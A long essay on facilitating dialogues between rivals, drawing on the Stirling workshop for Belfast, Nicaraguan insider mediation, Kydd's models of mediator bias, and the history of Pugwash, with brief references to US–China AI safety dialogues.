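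This time they combined T-group training with a method from the Tavistock Institute, where Emery had worked. In a Tavistock group, a consultant comments on how the group as a whole behaves, especially toward authority, and usually declines to lead it. Members who ask the consultant what to do may hear only that the group seems to want someone to rescue it. This is meant to be frustrating, so that people notice what they do when nobody takes charge. The participants also planned organizations to set up in Belfast, which called for more ordinary help.

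Two years later, four critics who had helped organize the workshop attacked it in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. In *The destructive application of group techniques to a conflict*, Boehringer, Bayley and colleagues (1974) argued that the workshop's goals were ill-defined and contradictory, and that it was therefore ineffective on its own terms and "harmful to many of the participants." They compared the Tavistock method to psychoanalysis. They conceded that some people might find it illuminating, but said it put participants through a punishing self-analysis, and they doubted the value of bringing it into a foreign culture.

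The organizers and consultants replied in the same issue with *Rationale, Research, and Role Relations in the Stirling Workshop* (Alevy, Bunker and colleagues, 1974). They answered criticisms of the theory, design and research, and attributed part of the disagreement to the two sides' different roles and commitments. That is plausible, but it applies to both sides. Six of the seven signatories worked at Yale, and all of them had been responsible for the project. Boehringer and colleagues were all based in Belfast, where they could more easily see what happened to participants after they came home, but were perhaps also more likely to blame the workshop for it.

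The organizers also had interviews with 40 of the 56 participants, held nine months after the workshop and reported in *The Impact of a Workshop upon Grass-Roots Leaders in Belfast* (Doob and Foltz, 1974). Many said the workshop had helped them personally, and some had carried out plans they made there, despite intimidation. Doob and Foltz themselves described the results as not clear-cut.

These interviews make it hard to believe that the workshop was simply destructive, but they don't refute the accusation. They depend on what people noticed in themselves and were willing to say, and sixteen participants are missing, who might well include anyone who was badly hurt. A workshop can also help many people and harm several others, in which case both articles would be partly right.

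The complaint about goals is easier to assess. Rouhana sorts the aims of published workshops into psychological, interpersonal, political and educational, and finds that organizers seldom explain how their methods serve those aims. The Stirling workshop had at least two kinds of aim, self-knowledge and practical plans for Belfast. A consultant who withholds guidance may help participants gain self-knowledge but make planning harder, and participants could reasonably have wondered which kind of help they were getting.

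### What the facilitator owes participants

A facilitator who asks people to lower their defenses has some responsibility for what happens to them afterwards. That responsibility begins with the invitation. Someone who agrees to "discuss Belfast with people from the other community" has not agreed to have a consultant interpret their relationship to authority, so the organizers have to describe the method clearly enough that people can refuse it.

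During the meeting, participants need to be able to leave a session without giving a reason and to talk to someone who is not running it. Group pressure makes both difficult. The people who stay may treat leaving as a lack of courage, and a trainer who believes in the method may agree with them.

Participants can also be harmed after the meeting. In Belfast they faced intimidation, so what they would tell their neighbors mattered as much as anything they had learned about themselves. A group can best plan its return while its members are still together, because what one member says at home can expose another. Facilitators should also check on people within days, because a follow-up at nine months, though sensible for measuring lasting effects, is much too late to help someone in distress.

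Experts from rival states are more likely to suffer professionally. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may think participants in an AI safety dialogue are dealing improperly with an adversary, which could damage their careers or credibility. They also warn that officials may mistake the meeting for an unauthorized attempt to influence foreign policy. They suggest that organizers point to earlier cooperation between rivals and invite people from other countries, so that the event looks less like a private US–China channel. This may well reduce the risk, but organizers still need to tell each participant about the risk before they accept.

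### Ways out of a deadlock

Facilitators have fairly standard responses to a moment like the one in the Fermeda assembly. Support for these responses comes mostly from practitioners' judgment, and du Pisani concludes that the timing of interventions, the format of discussion and the choice of technique need more attention.

The mildest move is to name the deadlock. At Fermeda, a facilitator might have remarked that each group was defending its own proposal and nobody had asked what the two had in common. Jones's comment about messy and orderly politics worked this way, and Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to point out when participants are talking past each other. The remark fails if it sounds like blame or if everyone already knows it. It also becomes less effective with repetition. Tavistock consultants do little except describe the group to its members, who may want some help after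 hearing several such descriptions.

Reframing means replacing the question under discussion. The participants might have got further by asking how herders could move safely than by asking who owned the Ogaden. But a Somali could fairly object that the new question assumes the border will stay where it is. A reframing makes things worse if one side sees it as a concession, and the facilitator often can't predict whether that will happen. It is safer to propose trying the new question for an hour while keeping the old one on the agenda.

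A facilitator can also take the group back to needs, where Kelman's agenda began. Ethiopians might then have talked about the railway, and Somalis about families divided by a border. This gives a group more to work with when its members have moved to solutions too quickly, as the two Fermeda groups may have done. Late in a meeting, though, it can feel like starting again. It can also reveal that the needs conflict, since a wish to live in one Somali state is hard to reconcile with a wish to keep Ethiopia whole.

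In a caucus, the facilitator meets one side privately. People can then admit that they would accept an idea if they could explain it at home, or that they are afraid of a colleague at the table. The other side may wonder what they are saying, and the facilitator may learn a secret that would break the deadlock but have no permission to use it. Offering every side equal time helps reduce suspicion, and the facilitator should settle what will stay private before the meeting begins. Caucusing is routine in mediation, but in a workshop it takes the most useful conversation out of the room where both sides could learn from it.

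When the main group deadlocks, Guest and colleagues recommend splitting participants into working groups, which might make it easier to find a position everyone can share. They based their advice on research on comparable events and writing on Track II diplomacy. The Fermeda workshop partly supports this recommendation, since small mixed groups did reach proposals there, but trouble began when they came back together.

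The remedy may be to ask each group for less than a complete settlement. At Fermeda, one group could have studied grazing and the other policing, so that their results would not compete. Each could have brought back several options with the objections to them, and a few people could have changed groups halfway through. If the meeting needs a text, everyone can work from a single draft. These changes would not have guaranteed agreement, but the assembly would not have started with two competing proposals.

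A hypothetical case lets people think without committing themselves. The facilitator might describe two invented countries, where herders from one need a well in the other, and ask what rules would be fair. Burton used a simpler device to show that perceptions differ. He asked participants to describe a picture, and they invariably saw different things in it. Both devices can seem childish to senior people. A hypothetical fails once participants recognize themselves in it, because they start arguing about which invented country is theirs. It works best when neither side can tell which answer would help its own case.

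Sometimes the group only needs a pause. At Burton's London meeting in December 1965, the participants and the panel talked for six hours a day and took coffee, lunch and tea together. Du Pisani explains that these breaks released tension and let people talk in smaller groups. At night the panel took stock, and the parties did the same at their embassies. People may come back rested from a longer break like this, but they may also come back with instructions. A facilitator who wants to reduce tension without hardening positions will therefore prefer a short shared break, such as lunch, to an overnight adjournment.

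Finally, the facilitator can record the disagreement. Each side states what it holds and why, and both check that the wording is accurate. The group can then discuss something else without anyone appearing to give in, and it keeps work that a failed vote would waste. Fermeda could have ended with both proposals on paper and a list of their differences. If the facilitator writes the record too early, while people are still changing their minds, it can tie them to what they said on the second day. If the record leaks, they may have to defend it in public.

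### When to let a disagreement stand

All these moves make sense only if the deadlock is worth breaking, as it usually is when it comes from a misunderstanding, a badly chosen question or someone's wounded pride. But a facilitator who treats every disagreement as if it had one of these causes will press people to give up views they hold for good reasons, and the pressure will fall hardest on whoever is outnumbered.

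Participants may also lack the authority to settle the point. Du Pisani compares them to trade union officials whose members reject the deal they reached with management. Six Somali academics and civil servants could not give up the Ogaden, and a statement suggesting they had would have endangered them without binding anyone. If the facilitator leaves such a question open, the group can use its remaining time on something its members can influence. Guest and colleagues give similar advice for AI dialogues, where participants may be able to work together on technical safety even if they cannot agree about US–China relations.

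Before moving on, the facilitator can repeat Kelman's restatement exercise by asking each side to explain why the other refuses. The facilitator should move on only if each side accepts the other's account of its reasons, which shows that they understand each other and still disagree.

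## Central American mediation in the 1980s: impartiality without neutrality

In 1988 a team of church leaders mediated between Nicaragua's government and Indian rebels on the country's Caribbean coast. Most of them came from the rebels' own communities, and the president had appointed one of the team to a national commission. Wehr and Lederach (1991), in *Mediating Conflict in Central America*, call such people insider-partials, meaning mediators from inside a conflict whom the parties trust because of personal ties. They contrast them with outsider-neutrals, whom the parties trust because they have no connection to either side. Roepstorff and Bernhard (2013), in *Insider Mediation in Peace Processes*, point out that Western mediation courses mostly teach the second type.

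### The Conciliation Commission

Fighting on the coast began in 1981, two years after the left-wing Sandinistas took power. *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace* (Mehuron, 1991) reports that the government moved nearly 20,000 Indians away from the Honduran border and that another 30,000 people fled to Honduras. The rebels, mostly Miskito Indians, wanted to run their own affairs. They had little regard for the Contras, the American-backed rebels trying to overthrow the government.

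In 1987 the presidents of Central America agreed on a regional peace plan, and the Indian leaders asked the Moravian Church, the main church on the coast, to open a channel to the Sandinistas. The two sides put the arrangement in writing the following January. Their *Agreement on the Functions of the Conciliation Commission* (1988), which the research institute INCORE has published, names each mediator. The mediators were to carry messages and to arrange and chair the meetings. They were also to make recommendations and bear witness to whether each side kept its promises, two jobs that a facilitator in Burton's tradition would have refused.

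The Moravians, led by Andy Shogreen, mostly belonged to the same Indian groups as the rebel leaders, but they had also built good relations with the Sandinistas in the early 1980s, according to Global Peace Warriors' *John Paul Lederach*. Gustavo Parajón, a Baptist pastor, headed the Protestant relief organization CEPAD. According to Christianity Today's *Evangelical Leader Named to National Peace Commission* (1987), President Daniel Ortega had chosen him as the citizen member of the National Reconciliation Commission, which monitored the regional peace plan. Lederach, an American Mennonite and sociologist, was the only foreigner. He served as technical assistant, so his later writing about the mediation describes his own work.

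Wehr and Lederach use the Spanish word *confianza* for the trust that such ties produce. It rests on a relationship that predates the mediation and continues after it. A pastor who misled the rebels would still have to live among them, while a foreign diplomat could leave. Insiders also know what each side really wants. Espiau, in *Internal and partial mediation*, adds that they usually share the political aims of the people around them and disagree only about methods, so they can say things that would sound hostile from anyone else.

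At the first meeting, the sides agreed to stop "offensive military action", a phrase that let them avoid the word "ceasefire". The talks broke down three times. When rebel leaders came home to speak at a stadium, a crowd of Sandinista sympathizers rioted and injured Lederach. People accused him both of informing for the CIA and of spying for the Sandinistas.

Mehuron, who relies on Lederach's account, credits the team with ending the war on the coast in 1988. However, *Waging Peace* (1989), from *Envío*, a Managua university magazine sympathetic to the government, counts about twenty separate accords with rebel detachments over three years. It credits local peace commissions, whose members were often the fighters' relatives, with helping to reach most of them. In November 1988 five rebel leaders and some 250 troops signed such an accord and kept their weapons. About 300 others remained in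 Honduras.

Insiders' ties alone cannot explain the result on the coast, though both accounts credit the insiders. Nicaragua had over 250 local peace commissions, and those in the rest of the country also consisted of priests, pastors, farmers and opposition politicians whom the Contras might trust. By late 1988 many of them had slowed or stopped. According to Envío, the commissions on the coast had something to offer because the government accepted the demand for autonomy there as legitimate. Elsewhere the Contras wanted to replace the government, and the commissions could not offer them that, whatever ties their members had.

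Ties can also cause distrust. One boy on the coast told Envío that the members of the new commission there were "all pro-Sandinistas." The same thing had happened among governments. Before 1987, the Contadora group (Mexico, Venezuela, Colombia and Panama) had tried to end Central America's wars. XCEPT's *Arias Peace Plan and the Esquipulas II Agreement* (2025) reports that the group lost leverage because the parties did not think it impartial. The regional plan that followed came from Óscar Arias, president of Costa Rica, which bordered Nicaragua and had a large stake in the outcome.

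A single mediator seldom has ties to both sides, so Wehr and Lederach recommend teams that combine insiders with outsiders. Espiau gives an example from Northern Ireland, where the Catholic priest Alec Reid and the Protestant minister Harold Good each worked on his own community and kept in touch with the other. The British and Irish governments later asked them to witness the paramilitaries' disarmament. Espiau thinks such a pair can be more impartial than one outsider.

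### Why a biased mediator may be easier to believe

The scholars Saadia Touval and William Zartman argued that a mediator does not have to be neutral, though many diplomats think so. In their view, mediators are seldom indifferent to the terms of a deal, and they succeed through leverage, meaning what they can offer or threaten. A country with ties to one side may be the only one able to change that side's position.

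Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that bias can make a mediator's warnings more believable, whether or not the mediator has leverage. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that the British would fight. This was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. Haig sympathized with Britain and wanted Argentina to withdraw, so he would have said the same thing if the British had been bluffing. In 1999 an envoy from Russia, which had no wish to see Serbia give way, warned Serbia that NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Serbia accepted NATO's terms soon afterwards, though Kydd acknowledges that another scholar doubts the warning made the difference.

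Kydd claims that people should distrust their enemy's friends and, less obviously, a mediator who favors nobody and only wants peace. He uses a model to show why. The numbers below are his, restated as shares of a disputed territory.

One country, the holder, has 60 percent of the territory, and the other, the challenger, has 40 percent. In a war the holder would have a 40 percent chance of winning everything and would bear costs worth 30 points of territory. The holder doesn't know the challenger's costs, which are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 points. If they are below 20, the challenger is "resolved", meaning it would rather fight than accept the present division. Otherwise it is "weak". The holder initially thinks the two are equally likely. A mediator then receives information about the challenger's type that is right 60 percent of the time, and tells the holder either "resolved"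 or "weak". The holder then makes one offer, which the challenger accepts or answers with war.

If the holder believes "weak", its best offer is to give up 10 points. If it believes "resolved", its best offer is about 18. Holding out therefore saves it about 8 points, at the price of a higher risk of war:

| What the mediator privately thinks | Risk of war after saying "weak" | Risk of war after saying "resolved" |
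|---|---|---|
| The challenger is probably weak | 20% | 3% |
| The challenger is probably resolved | 30% | 5% |

In both rows, "resolved" is the safer answer. A mediator who only wants peace will always give it. The holder knows this, so it learns nothing from the answer, goes back to its first guess and gives up 15 points.

Now suppose that the mediator values the holder's land as much as the holder does, and also loses 30 points if war breaks out. If the mediator thinks the challenger is weak, it expects about 42 points from telling the truth and 41 from lying. If it thinks the challenger is resolved, it expects 40 from telling the truth and 38 from lying. The mediator does better by telling the truth in both cases, so the holder can believe a warning. Mild sympathy would not be enough, because with these numbers the mediator must value the land at least 0.78 times as much as the holder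 does. If it values the land more than 1.38 times as much, it will start calling resolved challengers weak.

In this example, Kydd's formulas give an average risk of conflict of 12.5 percent whether or not the holder can believe the mediator, so his conclusion that mediation of this kind makes conflict less likely does not follow here. An honest mediator only helps the holder concede more to opponents who look resolved and less to those who look weak. With other starting beliefs, the risk can fall or rise.

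The mediator also needs a source of information besides the parties, who will bluff to a mediator as readily as to each other. Good mediators are rare because the ideal one favors the party being addressed but knows the other side well, and people who know a side well often come to sympathize with it, as Haig did with the British.

### Building trust needs a different mediator

Parties may also fail to reach an agreement because each expects the other to cheat. The mediator must then vouch for each side to the other, and Kydd (2006) finds that bias toward one side makes this harder. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd 2005), the working paper behind that article, contains the proof.

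In this model each side can cooperate or defect. Each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one side cooperates, it suffers a loss, and the side that defects gains an amount known only to itself. Kydd calls a side trustworthy if its gain from defecting alone is 1 or less, because it then has no reason to cheat a partner who cooperates. The mediator has some evidence about both sides and speaks to each in private.

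Kydd proves that in a single round, a mediator can be honest with both sides only by preferring no deal to a deal in which either side cheats the other. Suppose the mediator does not mind if side A cheats side B. To the mediator, B's cooperation can then only help, since it brings peace if A is honest and does no harm if A is not. Vouching for A makes B more likely to cooperate, so the mediator will vouch for A whatever the evidence, and B will ignore the mediator.

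For example, suppose that peace is worth 10 to the mediator and no deal is worth 0, and that B will disarm only if the mediator vouches for A, who has a 30 percent chance of keeping its word. A mediator who cares only about peace will vouch, because the expected value of doing so is 3. For a mediator who also counts a betrayal as a loss of 10, the expected value is 3 minus 7, or −4, so this mediator warns B instead. If A's chance of keeping its word were 90 percent, the second mediator's expected value would be 8, and it would vouch. B can learn about A's reliability only from the second mediator, because the first would vouch in both cases.

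In a dispute over territory or policy, this dislike of cheating can come from the mediator's own view of the issue. A mediator who prefers a compromise to total victory by either side will not want either to cheat, because cheating makes total victory more likely. The mediator must also not dread war so much that they would say anything to prevent it. So in both of Kydd's models, a mediator who has no view on the issue and only wants an agreement is not believable. To be believed, a mediator giving a warning must lean toward the side being warned, and a mediator giving reassurance must prefer an outcome between those the two sides want.

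Modelers who seem to disagree with Kydd do so partly because they define their terms differently. Robert Rauchhaus finds that "neutral" mediators can be credible about an opponent's resolve, but he means mediators whose preferred outcome lies between the two offers, whereas Kydd's "unbiased" mediator has no preferred outcome.

Kydd assumes that mediators are not committed to honesty for its own sake. A Moravian pastor may well have been, and both sides in Nicaragua could have known it. Reputation can also make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference, if the mediator wants to be used again and the parties stop using mediators who have vouched for a cheat. This fits insider-partials rather well, since they stay in the community, and the Nicaraguan commission had promised to monitor whether the parties complied.

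### What the data on wars can tell a workshop

Statistical studies give some support to the case for biased mediators. In one that Kydd cites, Christopher Gelpi examined mediation by state leaders in international crises between 1918 and 1988. A country that had challenged the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally, as one would expect if allies can persuade it to concede. But many of these mediators were great powers, and Kydd admits that they may have used rewards and threats instead of credible advice. He also cites Patrick Regan's finding that neutral interventions were associated with longer civil wars than biased ones. Regan studied military and economic intervention, so his finding provides little evidence about mediators.

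Isak Svensson, a Swedish political scientist, studied civil war peace agreements from 1989 to 2004 and found that those reached with biased mediators were more likely to include arrangements such as power sharing and security guarantees. He argues that a neutral mediator mainly wants the war to end and may accept an agreement with few such arrangements, while a biased one makes sure its own side is protected. Bernd Beber objected in 2012 that selection effects can distort such comparisons, because mediators are not assigned to wars at random. If friendly powers step in mainly when their ally is ready to settle, they will look effective even if their mediation makes no difference.

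Little of this applies directly to a meeting of experts. The studies measure concessions, settlements and the length of wars, but workshop participants have no territory to concede. The mediators in the studies were also often states. *Informality and the Social Art of Mediation* (Yawanarajah, 2021) distinguishes "power" mediators, who use incentives and sanctions, from "pure" mediators, who work through relationships. Nearly all workshop facilitators are "pure" mediators.

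Kydd's reasoning about credibility applies to these workshops better than the data do, especially on trust. He cites Kelman's view that unofficial meetings helped Israelis and Palestinians believe that the other side was ready for peace. A facilitator may have to say whether the other side's researchers are sincere, and a convener with strong views on AI risk could be credible on this if it would strongly object to either side cheating. Still, workshop participants depend less on a third party's word than the players in Kydd's model do, because they can question each other in person for three days.

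### When the sides are unequal

In the 1990s, Rouhana and Susan Korper raised a more troubling objection, arguing that the two sides in an unequal conflict want different things from a meeting. The stronger side tends to want better relations, which would leave existing arrangements in place, while the weaker side wants to change those arrangements. A facilitator who divides the time equally but keeps the talk on mutual understanding has in effect adopted the stronger side's agenda.

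Nicaragua shows how this can happen even when the chair is fair. The government came to the 1988 talks with an autonomy statute it had already made law. The rebel organization, Yatama, proposed a treaty of peace between Nicaragua and the "Indian nations", according to a Yatama text published by UN Peacemaker (2024). The commission was to apply normal parliamentary procedure, under which both sides could speak in turn. But procedure could not settle whether they were discussing amendments to a law or a treaty between nations. Starting from the law in force would have decided that question in the government's favor.

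One reply is that the weaker side has more to gain from the meeting itself. Rouhana notes that workshops teach each side about the other's politics firsthand, which matters most to the party with fewer resources for studying its opponent. This benefits the weaker side but does not change who holds the territory. Kelman replied, as he did about his ground rules, that any solution needs the stronger side's consent.

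A facilitator could instead help the weaker side openly, and risk losing the stronger one. *Disputing neutrality when mediation empowerment is perceived as bias* describes a quarrel between two friends over a loan. The lender had no documents, only a taped telephone call, and the mediator allowed her to play it. The other woman objected and accused the mediator of bias, and governments in a dispute would react at least as strongly.

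The most defensible way to handle inequality between the sides is probably to equalize what people need to take part, such as preparation time, legal advice and interpretation, and to let the weaker side put the inequality itself on the agenda. The stronger side may still dislike this, but it cannot easily call it partisan if the facilitator offers everyone the same help. The facilitator should not pretend that the meeting has made the sides equal.

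### Signs of an impartial process

Participants cannot see whether a facilitator is neutral at heart. They can check whether the process is fair, and most of the checks work even when the facilitator has strong opinions:

- Time how long each side speaks, leaving out interpretation. Equal time per delegation can still leave one side outnumbered, as at Fermeda.
- Ask who proposed each item on the agenda and which proposals the organizers dropped. A side that never gets its own first question discussed has a fair complaint.
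- Find out who chose the participants and the facilitators, and whether either side could object to a name. In Nicaragua both sides accepted the mediators by name, in writing.
- See whether the organizers disclosed all their funders before people accepted the invitation, and whether any funder had a say over the agenda or the guest list.
- If there is a closing text, compare the first draft with the last. Check who wrote the first one, how long each side had to read it in its own language, and whose changes survived.
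- Look at what happened to people who disagreed. They should be able to record a dissent or leave their names off the text, and the organizers should still invite them to the next meeting.

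## Pugwash: scientists' meetings run by people with a cause

The Pugwash Conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival states since 1957, would have failed several of these checks in their early years. One rich man paid for the first two meetings, attended them as a guest, and talked to newspapers as if the scientists belonged to him. The organizers also said openly that they wanted to stop the nuclear arms race, so they were not neutral about their subject. Soviet and Western scientists kept coming anyway, and the conferences outlasted the Cold War.

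### From a manifesto to a committee

In July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London on the danger of the hydrogen bomb. Eleven people signed it, including Albert Einstein, and it ended by calling on scientists to meet and discuss what to do. Russell, a staunch anti-communist, had worked on it with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. No Soviet scientist signed. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn had asked, with the Communist Party's approval, for a meeting to edit the final version, but Russell published it without one. The historian Fabian Lüscher thinks this may partly explain why no Soviet scientists signed. His essay appears in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse 2020), a collection that draws on Soviet archives as well as the organizers' own papers.

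Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist in Cleveland, offered to pay for the conference if it met at his lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Russell's circle disliked the condition and planned to meet in New Delhi instead. The Suez crisis of 1956 made travel too uncertain, so they accepted Eaton's offer. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met at the lodge in July 1957.

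That December five scientists formed a Continuing Committee to run further meetings. They were Russell, Skobel'tsyn, the British-based physicists Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat, and Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born American biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. From 1958 the committee had three members each from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It chose the place, program and guests for each meeting.

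Pugwash therefore had no third party of the kind Burton and Kelman provided. Its conveners came from the rival sides and joined in the arguments, and the British members came from a nuclear power allied with the United States. The committee looked more like the mixed teams that Wehr and Lederach recommend, in which each member has the trust of one side. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the Soviet group and could write to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more easily than any outsider could.

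### Closed meetings, with copies for heads of state

The committee first planned two kinds of meeting. Small private ones would bring together scientists who had influence with their governments, and large public ones would alarm the public. The third conference, held in Austria in September 1958, ended in Vienna before an audience of 10,000. Most Soviet scientists preferred large open meetings, and most Western ones preferred small closed ones. Rabinowitch told Rotblat in 1959 that scientists who wanted to rouse the public could ignore doubts about their respectability, but that a channel between governments needed the trust of the "establishments".

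By 1960 Pugwash had settled on closed meetings. Under the slogan "private but not secret", the organizers kept journalists out but sent the proceedings to past participants and heads of state. Reporting to governments is still normal in such dialogues, including the US–China talks on military AI.

The conferences resembled academic ones, according to Kraft and Sachse's (2020) introduction to the essays, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Participants read one another's papers in advance, then argued about them for three to five days in a good hotel, under the Chatham House Rule. The committee set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and filled the evenings with concerts, picnics and cocktail parties. The program also included working groups from 1961 and study groups on particular problems from later in the decade.

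Scientists came by personal invitation and in a private capacity. Rotblat, Secretary General from 1959 to 1973, told them in 1962 that they were "representing nobody but ourselves." The committee usually found new people by word of mouth, and someone who came one year could not count on being invited the next, which gave the committee a quiet means of discipline. National groups, which numbered ten by 1962 and over thirty by 1972, had some freedom, but each had to send the committee an annual report and a contribution to costs.

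### Setting allegiance aside

The organizers claimed that scientists shared a common language, because their training had taught them to weigh evidence in the same way. They also claimed that scientists could put national and political loyalties aside, at least for the length of a discussion.

The archives largely contradict the second claim. Soviet delegates received written directives before each conference. The directives for the 1958 conference at Lac Beauport, Canada, the second in the series, ran to twelve pages and told the delegates to present the government's proposals as their own. For the Austrian conference that September, the delegates were told to get the other participants to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East. Lüscher also compares two accounts of the 1960 Moscow conference. The official public statement described the discussions as cordial and constructive,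 but the Soviet delegates wrote in their internal report that the Americans had made accusations from the beginning.

Both accounts were written to persuade. The public statement was meant to show that scientists could get along, while the delegates had to convince the party that they had defended its line. The delegates may well have played up the quarrels, since a friendly conference would have been harder to justify at home.

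Chinese scientists were in a similar position. Kraft and Sachse summarize the historian Gordon Barrett's findings that the Chinese state strictly controlled its participants and that relations with Moscow strongly shaped China's part in Pugwash. Western scientists were freer to criticize their governments, but they too had loyalties, and the Americans worried constantly about what people at home would call them.

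Kraft and Sachse think the leaders knew that nobody could fully set aside their nationality. They call the two claims useful myths, because the claims gave scientists a reason to come and perhaps enough goodwill to return after a bad meeting. An exchange of letters from 1960 suggests how this worked. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May, Topchiev wrote to the Western committee members, urging them to speak out against American policy. Rabinowitch replied that they were all very unhappy about the setback to relations. He wanted to keep the network going, and he neither denounced Washington nor defended the flight. Both men could treat the exchange as one between colleagues, although Topchiev's letter could have come from the Soviet foreign ministry.

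Goodwill is probably only part of the explanation. Soviet scientists could attend only with their leaders' approval, and those leaders had their own reasons for wanting the meetings to continue.

### Eaton's money

Eaton's support for the conferences went well beyond his initial funding. His assistant, Betty Royon, and her staff ran the secretariat, typed up each day's proceedings overnight and mailed the finished volumes around the world. The organizers held the July 1959 meeting at Baden, near Vienna, without his help, and Rotblat thought it suffered from poor organization. The next month they met at Eaton's lodge again.

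He was also a friend of Khrushchev. On American television in May 1958 he compared the FBI unfavorably with the Gestapo, and in 1960 he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize at a ceremony in Pugwash. He held his own summer retreats at the lodge under the Pugwash name, and neither he nor the press did much to distinguish them from the scientists' conferences. Rabinowitch complained that the connection compromised the project in the United States and put off other American donors. He wanted a new name, but the committee kept the old one because people remembered it.

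Eaton affected how the discussions looked from outside, which was damaging enough for the Americans, even though nothing in the historian Carola Sachse's essay on him suggests that he steered them. The committee hesitated to break with him because he had friends in the press and might become an enemy. In June 1960 it decided to ease out Royon. Although the committee worried about looking pro-Soviet, it gave her secretarial work to Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet delegation's interpreter, who also worked for the KGB.

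That September a news agency reported that Eaton's "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would next meet in Moscow. The three American members of the committee then published a letter in Rabinowitch's *Bulletin*. They acknowledged that Eaton had paid for three conferences and much of a fourth, but denied that he had started them or influenced their content. They announced that they would take no more of his money, though he could still come as a guest.

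It is hard to say how much Eaton damaged their credibility, because so much else was going wrong. The organizers postponed the Moscow conference twice in 1960, first because too few suitable Americans had accepted and then because several withdrew. The withdrawals came during a presidential campaign and soon after the U-2 affair, and Soviet enthusiasm for Pugwash made the Americans even more nervous. Some American scientists objected for reasons unrelated to Eaton. Of 66 members of the National Academy of Sciences who answered a survey by Rabinowitch, 13 opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions or doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament.

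In 1961, after the break with him, a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd still held the connection against Pugwash in a hostile report. The American group was short of money for years afterwards, partly because other funders were wary of its reputation.

### Suspicion from both directions

Dodd's report portrayed the conferences as a tool of Soviet propaganda and the Western scientists as dupes. Some on the European left suspected instead that the American government controlled the conferences. The historian Paul Rubinson finds that the American group in the 1960s spent much more time worrying about a rumor that the CIA controlled it than about the charge of communist sympathies. Rubinson considers both accusations false.

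Attacks from both sides do not cancel out, though organizers sometimes take comfort in them. Both charges could be false, as Rubinson thinks, or each could be partly true of different people. The charge of leaning toward Moscow had some basis in the cause itself. The Soviet government was campaigning for a ban on nuclear tests without inspections, and Washington would not accept one. When the scientists at the first meeting warned against nuclear weapons, the Soviet press could present this as scientific approval of Soviet policy. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko proposed doing so, and the party's Central Committee ordered a press campaign. The scientists had not taken the Soviet side, but their cause suited Moscow much better than it suited Washington.

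The Western leaders tried to correct for this. They were careful with the word "peace", which many in the West heard as a Soviet slogan, and they invited Western scientists from the political right as well as the left.

### Governments and spies

Soviet participants belonged to their country's political and scientific elite, while Rotblat and Rabinowitch were outsiders in London and Washington. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this a paradox of state strength, because scientists from the more controlling state had less freedom to speak but could reach their leaders more easily.

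Western governments were slow to see any use in the meetings. British officials at first regarded them as communist front gatherings. In March 1960 Rabinowitch tried to win over George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, who told him, "I am not at all sure about the value of these conferences." Yet within a few months the British government had asked a senior nuclear official, John Cockcroft, to put together a reliable team for Moscow. It backed two conferences in 1962. It also tried to influence who was in the British delegation and what they would say, so the scientists, who had wanted governments to take notice, now had to worry about their independence.

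The evidence that intelligence services watched the meetings is good only for the Soviet side. Lüscher shows that Pavlichenko, officially a translator and Topchiev's aide, watched the first meeting for the KGB, and he was still attending in 1960. His presence limited what Soviet scientists could say in sessions, though some talked more freely to a Western colleague on a walk. On the American side, Sachse cites a May 1958 letter in which Eaton complained that the FBI and CIA were monitoring participants and spreading false information about them. Eaton had made his remark about the Gestapo earlier that month and was hardly a detached witness, so his letter does not establish that the agencies were watching, though they may well have been.

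### Did Pugwash change arms control?

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He lists these as background to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which he presents as a similar effort, and gives no evidence that Pugwash influenced any of them. Admirers give this kind of credit in retrospect, when a group has discussed a problem and governments have later signed a treaty on it.

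A stronger claim needs a record of an idea moving from a meeting to someone in power. The best example is well documented in the Soviet archives, but the idea was a proposal for another meeting. At Lac Beauport in 1958, the American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen Soviet and American scientists hold unofficial talks on disarmament. That June, Topchiev put the plan to Khrushchev, with the support of the minister and the chief scientist in charge of the Soviet atomic program, and the party leadership approved it within weeks. The talks took place after the Moscow conference in 1960 and grew into a standing Soviet–American study group.

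Topchiev also decided how ideas were presented to Soviet leaders. In 1959 he sent the Central Committee a paper in which Szilard argued for a stable balance of nuclear threats, along with his own assessment. He said the paper amounted to a "cynical price list" of cities for mutual destruction, and advised against printing it in the Soviet Union because a printed rebuttal would offend a useful contact.

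Much of the evidence on the American side concerns Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After the 1958 meeting at Lac Beauport, he told the president's science advisers that a test ban would not endanger American security. After the 1960 meeting in Moscow, he reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with the incoming president, John F. Kennedy, on a ban. He then became Kennedy's science adviser, and wrote in 1987 that his Pugwash contacts had been very important in his work for the test ban treaty. His reports are good evidence that information from the meetings reached Washington, but his claim that the contacts were very important is a participant's memory from more than twenty years later.

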